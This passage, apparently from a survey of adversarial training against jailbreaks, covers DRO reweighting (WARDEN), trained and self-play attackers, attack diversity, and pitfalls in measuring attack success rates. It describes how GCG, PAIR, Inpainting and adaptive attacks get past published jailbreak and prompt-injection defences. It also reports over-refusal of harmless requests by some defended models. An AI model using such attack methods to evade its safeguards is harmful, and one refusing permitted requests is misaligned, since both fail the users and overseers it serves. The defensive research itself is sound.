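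They started from a standard form of DRO called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which allows any $Q$ that gives no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its original probability. The worst $Q$ therefore puts all its weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. DAT's filter, which keeps the 16 highest-scoring prompts out of 1,000, does nearly the same thing with $\alpha=0.016$, except that it ranks prompts by a separate score instead of the training loss.

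When CVaR can put weight on any sentences, it tends to favor strange or ungrammatical ones, and the model learns to predict bad text. Oren and colleagues instead reweighted whole topics, which a clustering algorithm had found, and kept the relative weights of sentences within each topic fixed. They also measured the loss relative to a simple baseline model for each topic, since some topics are hard for any model to predict. The resulting method, topic CVaR, lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase that the added news had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from a different website.

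Both problems can occur with jailbreak data. A training prompt may have a high loss because the request is actually harmless and the model rightly answers it. The loss in CAT and MixAT also depends on how predictable the harmful response is, which has little to do with how vulnerable the model is. CAPO subtracts the frozen model's log-probabilities, which work much like a baseline.

### WARDEN

Zhang and colleagues brought KL-based DRO to adversarial training for refusals, in a method they call WARDEN. It leaves the attack unchanged. CAT, CAPO or MixAT produces a loss $L_\theta$ for each attacked prompt, and WARDEN changes only how the trainer combines these losses. With $P_n$ for the training set, the objective is

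$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\le\epsilon}\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[L_\theta]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\Big\}$$

The radius $\epsilon$ limits the reweighting, and $\kappa$ is a small penalty that keeps the computation stable. Since $L_\theta$ already includes the inner maximisation, WARDEN looks for the worst reweighting of approximate local worst cases.

Trying out every $Q$ would be impossible, but convex duality reduces the search to a single number $\lambda$:

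$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big\}$$

The sum $\tau=\lambda+\kappa$ acts as a temperature. When the trainer updates the model, example $i$ has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose four prompts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. At a temperature of 1, the prompt with the highest loss gets about 71% of the weight, and at a temperature of 10 it gets about 29%. A radius of $\epsilon=0.1$ corresponds to a temperature just under 2.2, at which that prompt gets about 46%.

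The right temperature changes during training. If all four losses shrink to a tenth of their size, a fixed temperature of 1 gives the hard prompt only 29% of the weight, whereas solving for the temperature again at the same radius still gives it 46%, as long as $\kappa$ is small. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two ways of adjusting $\lambda$. One learns $\lambda$ by gradient steps, starting from 5. The other solves for the best $\lambda$ again in every batch, which takes little time because the problem is convex and has only one variable.

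In both versions, the weights add up to 1 within each batch. A hard prompt therefore counts for more than easier prompts in its batch, but a batch full of hard prompts counts no more than a batch of easy ones. This only approximates the worst reweighting of the whole training set.

### What reweighting achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests in four ways: unmodified, with human-written jailbreaks, with AutoDAN and with GCG. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over these four tests, in percent.

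| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | Learned $\lambda$ | Re-solved $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3 | 0 | – |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama2-7B | CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama2-7B | CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 |
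| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 3.1 | 1.25 | – |

The most convincing result is for CAPO on Mistral, where re-solving $\lambda$ cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, with a drop on all four tests. The model still answered 95% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 97.5% before. However, the baseline, a retrained CAPO model, was weak. GCG succeeded against it 55% of the time, compared with 20% for the CAPO model of Xhonneux and colleagues, which refused about a third of the harmless requests.

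On Zephyr, much of CAPO's improvement may come from refusing too much. With the re-solved $\lambda$, the model answered only 47.5% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On Llama3, CAT with a learned $\lambda$ reached an ASR of zero but answered only 65% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Llama3 case but not the Zephyr one.

The gains on MixAT are too small to support a firm conclusion, since a single request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points. The whole improvement on Llama3, from 3.1% to 1.25%, comes from GCG succeeding on two requests instead of five. The comparison also pairs the released MixAT model with a new training run that uses WARDEN. On the same base model, the released and retrained versions of CAT differ by 5 points without any reweighting, so retraining alone could explain the gains on MixAT.

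The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. The tests omit PAIR, which exposed CAT's main weakness, as well as TAP and PAP. Even against the undefended Llama3, the four tests average only a 5% attack success rate, although the MixAT suite, which includes those three attacks, broke it on 90% of requests.

Zhang and colleagues varied the radius $\epsilon$ for CAPO on Mistral. The average ASR was lowest around $\epsilon=0.1$ and rose again for larger values, while usefulness stayed about the same. They suggest that a few extreme examples dominate training when the radius is large, which resembles what Oren and colleagues found with individual sentences.

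How $\lambda$ was set mattered more. Re-solving it gave an ASR of 20.6%, learning it gave 36.9%, and fixing it at 5 gave 53.6%, which is nine points worse than CAPO without reweighting. A temperature that high should behave much like an ordinary average unless the losses are very spread out, so part of the nine-point gap may be variation between training runs. Re-solving $\lambda$ improved on CAPO without reweighting by more than twice that gap.

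WARDEN cannot help with prompts that are absent from the data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with ten ways of asking, both training prompts end up with zero loss, so reweighting them changes nothing and the six failures on other prompts remain.

### Searching again after training

To reach new prompts, the search for the worst distribution has to cover a generator's output instead of a fixed list. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), an early method, searches for a varied set of attacks and then trains on them. It stores the attacks in an archive, a ten-by-ten grid with harm categories on one axis and attack styles on the other. Each cell holds one prompt. At every step, a language model rewrites a prompt from the archive to fit another cell, and a judge model compares the responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current one. The prompt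 that drew the more harmful response stays in the cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) extended the archive to keep several prompts per cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 such archives against Llama-2-7B, 1,500 prompts in all, and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then ran the search again against the trained model, and 39% of the prompts in the new archives worked.

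The 0.3% is an average over attacks that suited the old model, while the 39% comes from attacks adapted to the new one. Both used the same search method and the same grid, so the 0.3% is very weak evidence of how the new model would hold up against an attacker who can search again. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and training to help. A trained attacker makes this loop continuous, because the attacking model and the defender learn at the same time.

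### A trained attacker solves WARDEN's problem over a generator

A trained attacker is a language model $\rho$ that receives a harmful request and writes a new prompt $x$ for it. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker with $R(x)$ when the defender fails. Most methods also penalise it for moving away from a frozen reference model $\rho_{\text{ref}}$, so that it keeps writing readable text. For each request, the attacker then solves

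$$\max_\rho\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}[R(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}})$$

This is WARDEN's inner problem at a fixed temperature, with different names. The best attacker and the value it achieves are

$$\rho^*(x)\propto\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta\log\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(x)/\beta}\big]$$

The value is the same log-sum-exp expression as in WARDEN, and the weights have the same exponential form.

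| | WARDEN | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | the training prompts | everything the reference model can write |
| What the worst distribution raises | adversarial loss | attacker's reward |
| Temperature | follows from the radius $\epsilon$ | $\beta$, chosen by hand |
| Solution | exact for each batch | approximate, by reinforcement learning |

A very large $\beta$ leaves the reference model unchanged and gives an average over a fixed generator, as in DAT without its filter. A very small $\beta$ gives the single worst prompt.

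A language model gives every text some probability, so this attacker can in principle reach any prompt, but the penalty keeps it close to ordinary language. Suppose the reward is the probability of a harmful answer and $\beta=0.1$. The exponential factor can then raise a prompt's odds relative to another's by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model writes some successful prompt one time in a billion, the best attacker writes it at most about twice in 100,000 attempts, and GCG strings are far rarer still.

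The equivalence with DRO also requires the attacker's reward to equal the defender's loss. Otherwise, the attacker finds the worst distribution for some other goal.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both roles, in a method called Self-RedTeam. Training used 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each round goes as follows:

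1. As attacker, the model reasons in private and rewrites a request. It disguises a harmful request as harmless, or makes a harmless one look dangerous without changing its intent.
2. As defender, the same model answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A classifier labels the rewritten request as harmful or not, and the response as harmful or not and as a refusal or not.
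4. The defender earns a reward for safe responses and for refusing only what is harmful. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a reward for keeping the original intent.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles, with a KL penalty.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues proved that if such a game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns a reward of zero and an unsafe answer earns a negative reward. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium reward is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

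The theorem describes an ideal end point that training is not guaranteed to reach. It also assumes that the attacker can use any prompt. With the KL penalty, the best attacker instead follows the exponential formula, so a rare prompt can remain dangerous even though the attacker rarely uses it.

The experiments usefully include a defender trained with the same reinforcement learning method on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-14B on three collections of ready-made jailbreaks. The training data for both trained models also included ordinary conversations.

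| Test set | Undefended | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Self-play helped clearly on WildJailbreak, slightly on HarmBench and not at all on DAN. Liu and colleagues also tested it against attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR's success rate was 10.8%, down from 21.8% on the undefended model. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. These comparisons leave out the defender trained on fixed attacks, so they don't show whether the improvement came from using an attacker that changes during training.

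### Separate attacker and defender

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) criticised two features of self-play in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. First, a model that practises writing attacks has to stay capable of harmful output, so they trained the attacker and defender as separate models. Second, they argued that a strictly opposed reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which teaches nothing about jailbreaks. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender declines to answer directly.

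With this change, the attacker no longer searches for the defender's worst loss, so the match with DRO is only approximate. This seems a sensible tradeoff, because the worst case under a flawed loss may be useless for training.

AdvGame also replaces numerical scores with a judge model that compares two responses and picks the better one. The next table shows success rates in percent for attacks run directly against each model.

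| Model | Attack | Undefended | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | PAIR | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | TAP | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GCG | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP and about the same against GCG. One would expect this from an attacker that stays close to ordinary language. The Llama model's robustness came with some over-refusal. Its compliance with harmless requests that look like jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although its compliance on XSTest rose slightly.

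Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 69.6% for the undefended model and 8.5% with the full method. It was 16.6% when the attacker learned the output format but not how to attack better, 30.8% when the judge scored responses separately instead of comparing them, and 49.5% when the training text came from the current models rather than from slowly changing averages of their recent versions.

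Paulus and colleagues conclude that training the attacker is important. It halved the failures on this test but made almost no difference on HarmBench's ready-made attacks (4.7% compared with 5.1%). Most of the improvement over the undefended model remained with an untrained attacker, and the judge and the averaging had larger effects than training the attacker. However, a fixed set of prompts may understate what a trained attacker contributes, and they did not repeat PAIR or TAP for the reduced versions.

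### Why attackers repeat themselves

A trained attacker adds variety to the training data only if it keeps finding different attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone, against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic from a list of 35. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 with self-play.

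Under the formula for the best attacker, two prompts with the same reward have equal exponential factors, so their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model and no such collapse occurs between them. But when $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward become large differences in frequency. With $\beta=0.1$, a prompt that works 90% of the time gains a factor of $e^3$, about 20, over one that works 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning adds another problem because the attacker learns only from the prompts it samples. If an attack happens to succeed early, the attacker tries it more often and has fewer chances to discover others.

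Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to find where the loss of attack diversity begins. In each iteration, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, with success as the only reward. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, relative to the untrained attacker. After 12 iterations, diversity had fallen to 0.496 with a frozen defender and to 0.891 with a defender that trained too. Training the defender delayed the loss but did not prevent it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes the same loss in three earlier runs.

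The data fit the explanation that successful attacks lead to more attacks like them. From the first iteration, successful attacks were less varied than the full set. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. The training rule has no term for variety. It compares the 16 attacks on each request with one another, then makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely.

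These results come from one run per condition, and Tava did not test a different reward, so the cause remains an inference. The KL penalty's weight was also fixed at a very low 0.005. Given the formula, a stronger penalty is the obvious remedy, but it was not tested. Halving the attacker's learning rate made little difference.

### Keeping attacks varied and remembered

The simplest remedy is to reject new attacks that look too much like old ones. Rainbow Teaming discards a rewritten prompt if it shares too much wording with its parent. In one archive, this filter reduced the share of prompts that worked from 99% to 92%, but it also reduced the overlap in wording between prompts from 0.79 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap.

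An attacker can pass such a filter by rephrasing the same trick. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, therefore reward variety of strategy instead of wording. Their grid has 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack, or 120 cells, and the attacker must name a cell for every prompt it writes. Let $H$ be the entropy of the archive's distribution over cells, which is highest when all cells are equally full. The extra reward for a prompt $x$ is

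$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(\text{archive with }x)-H(\text{archive})}{\max_b\big[H(\text{archive with a prompt in cell }b)-H(\text{archive})\big]}\right)$$

A prompt in the emptiest cell earns almost the full reward of 1, while one in an overfull cell earns nothing. The division keeps the reward from fading during training, since a single prompt hardly changes the entropy of a large archive. Failed attacks earn half the reward, which gives the attacker a reason to explore cells where no attack has worked yet. The attacker could collect the reward by naming the wrong cell. Yu and colleagues try to limit this by first training the attacker on labelled examples and by checking its labels afterwards.

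DACE also deals with the defender's forgetting. As the attacker moves on to new prompts, the defender gets less practice on the old ones and may become vulnerable to them again. With exact reweighting, an old attack would regain its weight as soon as it worked again, but a trained attacker has to rediscover it. DACE keeps successful attacks and mixes some of them into each batch. For every stored attack, it tracks $s$ successes and $f$ failures and estimates the chance of success as

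$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

The trainer reduces both counts by 10% each round because older results are less informative about the current defender. It chooses attacks for replay by drawing a random value from each attack's range of plausible success rates and taking the attacks with the highest draws. Attacks with few trials have a wide range, so the trainer occasionally tests them again.

A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the defender refuses it in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49, which is still above the cut-off of 0.45, so a single lucky refusal doesn't remove a dangerous prompt. A second refusal in the following round lowers the estimate to 0.38, and the trainer deletes the attack.

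Yu and colleagues report that DACE covers more strategies than earlier co-training methods and makes the defender more robust to unfamiliar attacks. Its measure of variety still depends on the grid, whose ten styles come unchanged from Rainbow Teaming. An attacker that found an entirely new tactic would have to assign it to one of those styles, and would earn no extra reward if that cell was already crowded.

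## How robustness is measured

Attack success rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Dékány and colleagues trained a Llama3-8B model with MixAT and GCG seeds and released it. They reported an ensemble attack success rate of 15% for this model, while the DAT paper reports 77%.

### From a request to a percentage

Researchers measure an attack success rate (ASR) roughly as follows:

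1. Choose a set of harmful requests.
2. Run the attack on each request within a fixed budget, such as 500 steps of GCG or 20 rounds of PAIR.
3. Have the model answer the resulting prompts, once or many times each.
4. Show each answer to a judge model, together with the original request. Some judges say only whether the answer is harmful. Others give a score, and the researchers choose a threshold above which an answer counts as harmful.
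5. Count the attack as successful on a request if the answer is harmful or, with several answers, if at least one of them is.

The ASR is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. The tests of MixAT, DAT and WARDEN differ at almost every step.

| | MixAT | DAT | WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench | 40 from HarmBench |
| Attacks | plain request, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG, human-written | plain request, PAIR, GCG, Best-of-N, Inpainting | plain request, AutoDAN, GCG, human-written |
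| PAIR budget | 20 searches of 3 rounds | 1 search of 20 rounds | not used |
| GCG budget | 500 steps | not stated | not stated |
| Judge | HarmBench's classifier | StrongREJECT, threshold 0.5 | not stated |

The budget is hard to standardise because attacks on text, unlike attacks on images, have no natural radius to hold fixed. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) propose comparing attacks by effort instead. Their software toolbox for testing robustness, *AdversariaLLM*, records queries, running time and the number of arithmetic operations, and it separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling answers to it. Most of the effort in GCG goes into finding a prompt, while nearly all of it in Best-of-N goes into sampling, so which attack looks more efficient can depend on which kind of effort matters to the attacker.

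### Combining several attacks

Let $b_{ij}$ be 1 if attack $j$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $n$ requests,

$$\text{ASR}_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n b_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{ens}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_j b_{ij}$$

The ensemble ASR on the right always lies between two limits:

$$\max_j\text{ASR}_j\;\le\;\text{ASR}_{\text{ens}}\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\ \sum_j\text{ASR}_j\Big)$$

The ensemble ASR equals the highest individual ASR if one attack succeeds on every request where any other does, and it equals the sum of the individual ASRs if no two attacks succeed on the same request. In *MIXAT*, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr, but the ensemble ASR was 70%. If the seven attacks had succeeded independently, it would have been about 83%. The attacks therefore overlap somewhat, but each finds failures that others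 miss.

Adding an attack to the suite can raise the ensemble ASR but never lower it. The ensemble ASR is therefore a lower bound on the share of these requests for which some attack could succeed, and 100% minus the ensemble ASR is an upper bound on robustness. Hu and colleagues reverse the direction when they call their ensemble ASR a "lower bound on robustness". This matters because a low ensemble ASR can come from a robust model or from a weak suite.

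Testing is subject to the same two errors as training. The attack suite only approximates the inner maximisation, so testing misses failures near the tested requests if the suite lacks the attacks that would expose them. The requests are also only a sample of the population, and if they are unrepresentative, testing can miss failures on other kinds of request.

### What forty requests can show

If a model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures on 40 randomly chosen requests is $(1-p)^{40}$. At $p=8.8\%$, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. A perfect score on 40 requests is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. The table gives exact 95% intervals for several results.

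| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 6% to 30% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 16 of 240 | 6.7% | 4% to 11% |

MixAT's rise from no failures on 40 requests to 6.7% on 240 is well within the first interval.

These intervals account only for chance in which requests are tested, and they assume a random sample. Dékány and colleagues instead took the first 40 suitable requests in HarmBench's test set. The attacks also add randomness. When Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same CAT model on the same requests, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of them. Results varied much less for models that were very robust or very weak, as expected, because an attack that almost always or almost never works on a request usually gives the same result each time.

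The choice of benchmark can matter more than its size. Dékány and colleagues tested models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and 40 from XSTest, using the plain requests and the PAP, TAP and PAIR attacks. On HarmBench, R2D2 and PAP-AT, the model trained only on paraphrases, did about equally badly, with ensemble ASRs of 70% and 67.5%. On XSTest, R2D2's ensemble ASR was 95% and PAP-AT's was 15%. PAIR's ASR against R2D2 was 7.5% on HarmBench and 87.5% on XSTest. This may be partly because R2D2 had learned to refuse requests worded as commands, which are common in HarmBench.

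### One model, three success rates

Three papers tested the same undefended Llama3-8B model. The table shows their success rates in percent.

| Attack | *MIXAT* | Hu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47.5 | 39 | 10 |
| Plain request | 25 | 33 | 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 22.5 | – | 0 |
| Human-written | 82.5 | – | 7.5 |

Sampling error could explain the difference between 47.5% and 39% for GCG, because the 47.5% is 19 successes in 40, which gives an interval of about 32% to 64%. The 33% for plain requests comes from sampling 1,000 answers per request, which gives the model many more chances to fail.

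The low figures from Zhang and colleagues are harder to explain. They followed MixAT in using 40 HarmBench requests, so the choice of requests is probably not the reason. A weaker GCG attack could account for the 10%, but not for the low rate on plain requests, which involve no search. A stricter judge also seems an unlikely explanation, because their results on the undefended Zephyr are close to MixAT's (77.5% versus 85% for GCG, and 82.5% versus 85% for plain requests).

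That suggests a cause specific to how they ran Llama3. One possible cause is the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model reads it. Beyer and colleagues found that non-standard templates are a common problem, and warn that changing the system message can make a model more or less robust. Zhang and colleagues don't give enough detail to check this.

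Zhang and colleagues may also have counted results differently for the human-written jailbreaks. With 40 requests and one result for each, every rate would be a multiple of 2.5%, but several of the reported rates, including 0.5% and 8.5%, are not. These rates would fit an average over five jailbreaks per request, which is lower than the share of requests for which at least one jailbreak succeeds.

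Nearly all of the gap between 15% and 77% for the MixAT model with GCG seeds comes from Inpainting, an attack that the MixAT suite did not contain. In Hu and colleagues' test, the success rates of GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and the plain request add up to 10%, so these four attacks together broke at most 10 of the 100 requests. Without Inpainting, the DAT suite would have made the model look about as robust as MixAT's own suite did.

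The choice of judge probably explains part of Inpainting's high success rate. When Lüdke and colleagues tested Inpainting against MixAT, they measured a 45% success rate with HarmBench's judge, which Dékány and colleagues had also used, and about twice that with StrongREJECT. The 45% is still three times the 15% originally reported for MixAT.

Numerical precision seems to matter less. Dékány and colleagues normally compress model weights to four bits, which makes models look slightly more robust. A version of MixAT on Zephyr that they trained without compression had an ensemble ASR of 15% with compressed weights and 22.5% with the original ones.

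### Errors in the attack code

A bug in the attack can make a model look robust. GCG searches over tokens, but a real attacker usually has to send text, and some token sequences can't be produced by tokenizing any text. Earlier programs checked for this by converting only the added suffix to text and back, so they missed cases where the end of the request and the start of the suffix merge into one token.

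Beyer and colleagues check the whole conversation instead. Across 3,000 GCG runs and 750,000 candidate prompts, their filter rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for an existing program. The difference is small on average but affected 94% of the runs. Together with corrections to spacing and end-of-turn tokens, the filter raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm.

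Software can save time by answering several prompts of different lengths at once, but this can also change the answers, which in principle it should not. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard function for doing this reproduced the first 256 tokens of the one-at-a-time answer only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for a corrected function. For R2D2, the standard function's answers typically differed starting at the first token. This might help explain why published success rates for PAIR against R2D2 range from 7.5% to 60%, although that is a guess.

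Hu and colleagues tested with this toolbox, while Dékány and colleagues used HarmBench's code, one of the earlier programs that check only the suffix. The bug does not seem to explain much of the gap between the two GCG figures for the undefended Llama3, since the corrected code gave the lower rate.

### Asking more than once

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Many robustness tests use a temperature of zero, but users of a chat service generally get some randomness and can repeat a request.

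Dékány and colleagues tested the effect of sampling temperature on their Llama3 MixAT model under GCG attacks, drawing ten answers to every prompt at each temperature. As temperature rose, the average share of harmful answers hardly changed, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten went up.

These two results are compatible. If $p_i$ is the chance that one answer to prompt $i$ is harmful, the two measures are

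$$\text{average}=\frac1n\sum_i p_i\qquad\qquad\text{at least one in }k=\frac1n\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Suppose a model always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. The average failure rate is 10%, and so is the share of prompts with at least one failure in ten samples. If the model instead fails 10% of the time on every prompt, the average is still 10%, but the share with at least one failure in ten samples is 65%. At temperature zero, each prompt's failure probability $p_i$ is 0 or 1, so the two measures agree. Raising the temperature can spread the same average risk over more prompts.

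A test at temperature zero can therefore greatly understate the risk from a persistent user.

### How far to trust the judge

Judge models make mistakes. Let $r$ be the true share of requests on which the attack succeeds, $f$ the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and $m$ the share of real successes that it misses. The measured rate is then

$$(1-m)\,r+f\,(1-r)$$

With a false positive rate of $f=5\%$ and a false negative rate of $m=10\%$, a true attack success rate of 50% is measured as 47.5%, but a true rate of zero is measured as 5%. False positives therefore matter most for the strongest defences, whose reported rates are often only a few percent.

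There is little published agreement on which judge to use. Beyer and colleagues' companion package, JudgeZoo, includes 13 judges from earlier work. Beyer and colleagues say the judges trained for this task agree poorly with people, have buggy code or are hard to run at scale. Results from general-purpose models acting as judges are hard to compare across papers because researchers use different models and instructions. JudgeZoo warns users when their settings differ from those of the original paper. These warnings make results easier to reproduce but don't make the judges more accurate, and Beyer and colleagues give no error rates for the 13 judges.

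Repeated attempts make the judge's false positives more damaging. If an attack needs only one success in 1,024 tries, a single wrongly flagged answer is enough to count it as successful. With a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of answers, the attack would appear to succeed on about 64% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

StrongREJECT does not seem to make this mistake with ordinary refusals. Hu and colleagues sampled 200,000 answers from the CAT version of Llama3, with 1,000 answers to each of 100 plain requests and 1,000 to each request's Best-of-N variations. StrongREJECT scored none of them above the threshold. But answers to Inpainting's prompts seem harder to judge, given how much the two judges disagree about them. Having people read a sample of the supposed successes would show how often StrongREJECT is wrong.

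### Attackers who know the defence

Most published tests use attacks that existed before the defence did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. For each defence, they picked the attack that seemed most likely to work, adapted it and gave it substantial resources. They chose from gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with a language model and a contest with over 500 human participants.

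Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against two prompt-injection defences, which mark or repeat the trusted text, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO, which adds an optimised defensive prompt against jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time against reinforcement learning and 96% against gradient search. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the judge.

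A defence can also fail against fixed attacks if they differ enough from those its designers had in mind. In the MixAT paper's tests, human-written jailbreaks succeeded on every request against Llama3 with RPO, compared with 82.5% of requests without it.

In later tests of SecPO, Chen and colleagues followed some of this advice by searching for attacks directly against each defended model. The searches showed that Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues had chosen, was vulnerable. SecPO did much better, but the searches were general-purpose, and an attack designed for SecPO would be a stronger test.

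The tests of MixAT and DAT have a similar limitation. GCG and PAIR search against the defended model, so they are not static, but neither paper redesigned them to exploit how its defence works. An ensemble ASR of 15% or 36% covers only the attacks in the suite, and an adaptive attacker may succeed far more often.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much effort it takes to break each defence, and they warn against using their figures to rank defences. Ignoring effort is reasonable when judging whether a defence is secure, but less useful when comparing training methods, because two models can both fail eventually while one takes a thousand times as many attempts. Plotting attack success against effort would show that difference. Beyer and colleagues' toolbox makes this easier because it tests the prompt at every step of the attack by default.

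### Testing robustness across a population

To show that training has closed the distribution gap, researchers need to test with both prompts and kinds of attack that the training data did not cover. PAP is not a sufficient test of MixAT, nor is Inpainting a sufficient test of DAT, because each supplied training data for that method, and new prompts from the same source may share wording or structure that the model has learned to recognise.

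A stronger test of DAT would use prompts from a different generator. Another diffusion model would help, but if it was trained on similar text, it may miss similar kinds of prompts. Past-tense rewordings and translations would be more independent of the original generator. A trained attacker or human testers could supply prompts that a fixed generator would be unlikely to produce.

The underlying requests must also be new. MixAT's training requests resemble the HarmBench requests in its tests. DAT uses separate benchmarks for training and testing, which is better, but two benchmarks can still contain nearly the same request. Researchers would have to find and remove these near-duplicates, and ideally keep some whole categories of harm out of training.

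The result also depends on what the test averages. The population robust risk is an average over prompts, whereas Inpainting's success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of about a thousand prompts works. If every request were equally vulnerable and the prompts were independent, a 77% success rate would require only about 0.14% of the prompts to work. A test should therefore report both the share of individual prompts that succeed and the share of requests for which at least one does.

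## The direct comparison of MixAT and DAT

Only one published experiment seems to test both methods on the same requests, and it is in the paper that introduced DAT. Hu and colleagues trained DAT models from Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and attacked them with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. For MixAT, they used the released models with GCG seeds, which had the lowest ensemble attack success rates (ASRs) on these two base models in *MIXAT*. They trained the CAT models themselves and downloaded the LAT and circuit-breaker models. Circuit breaking is a different kind of defence that retrains the model's internal representations of harmful content so that they lead to a refusal.

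The table shows success rates in percent.

| Base model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama3-8B | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
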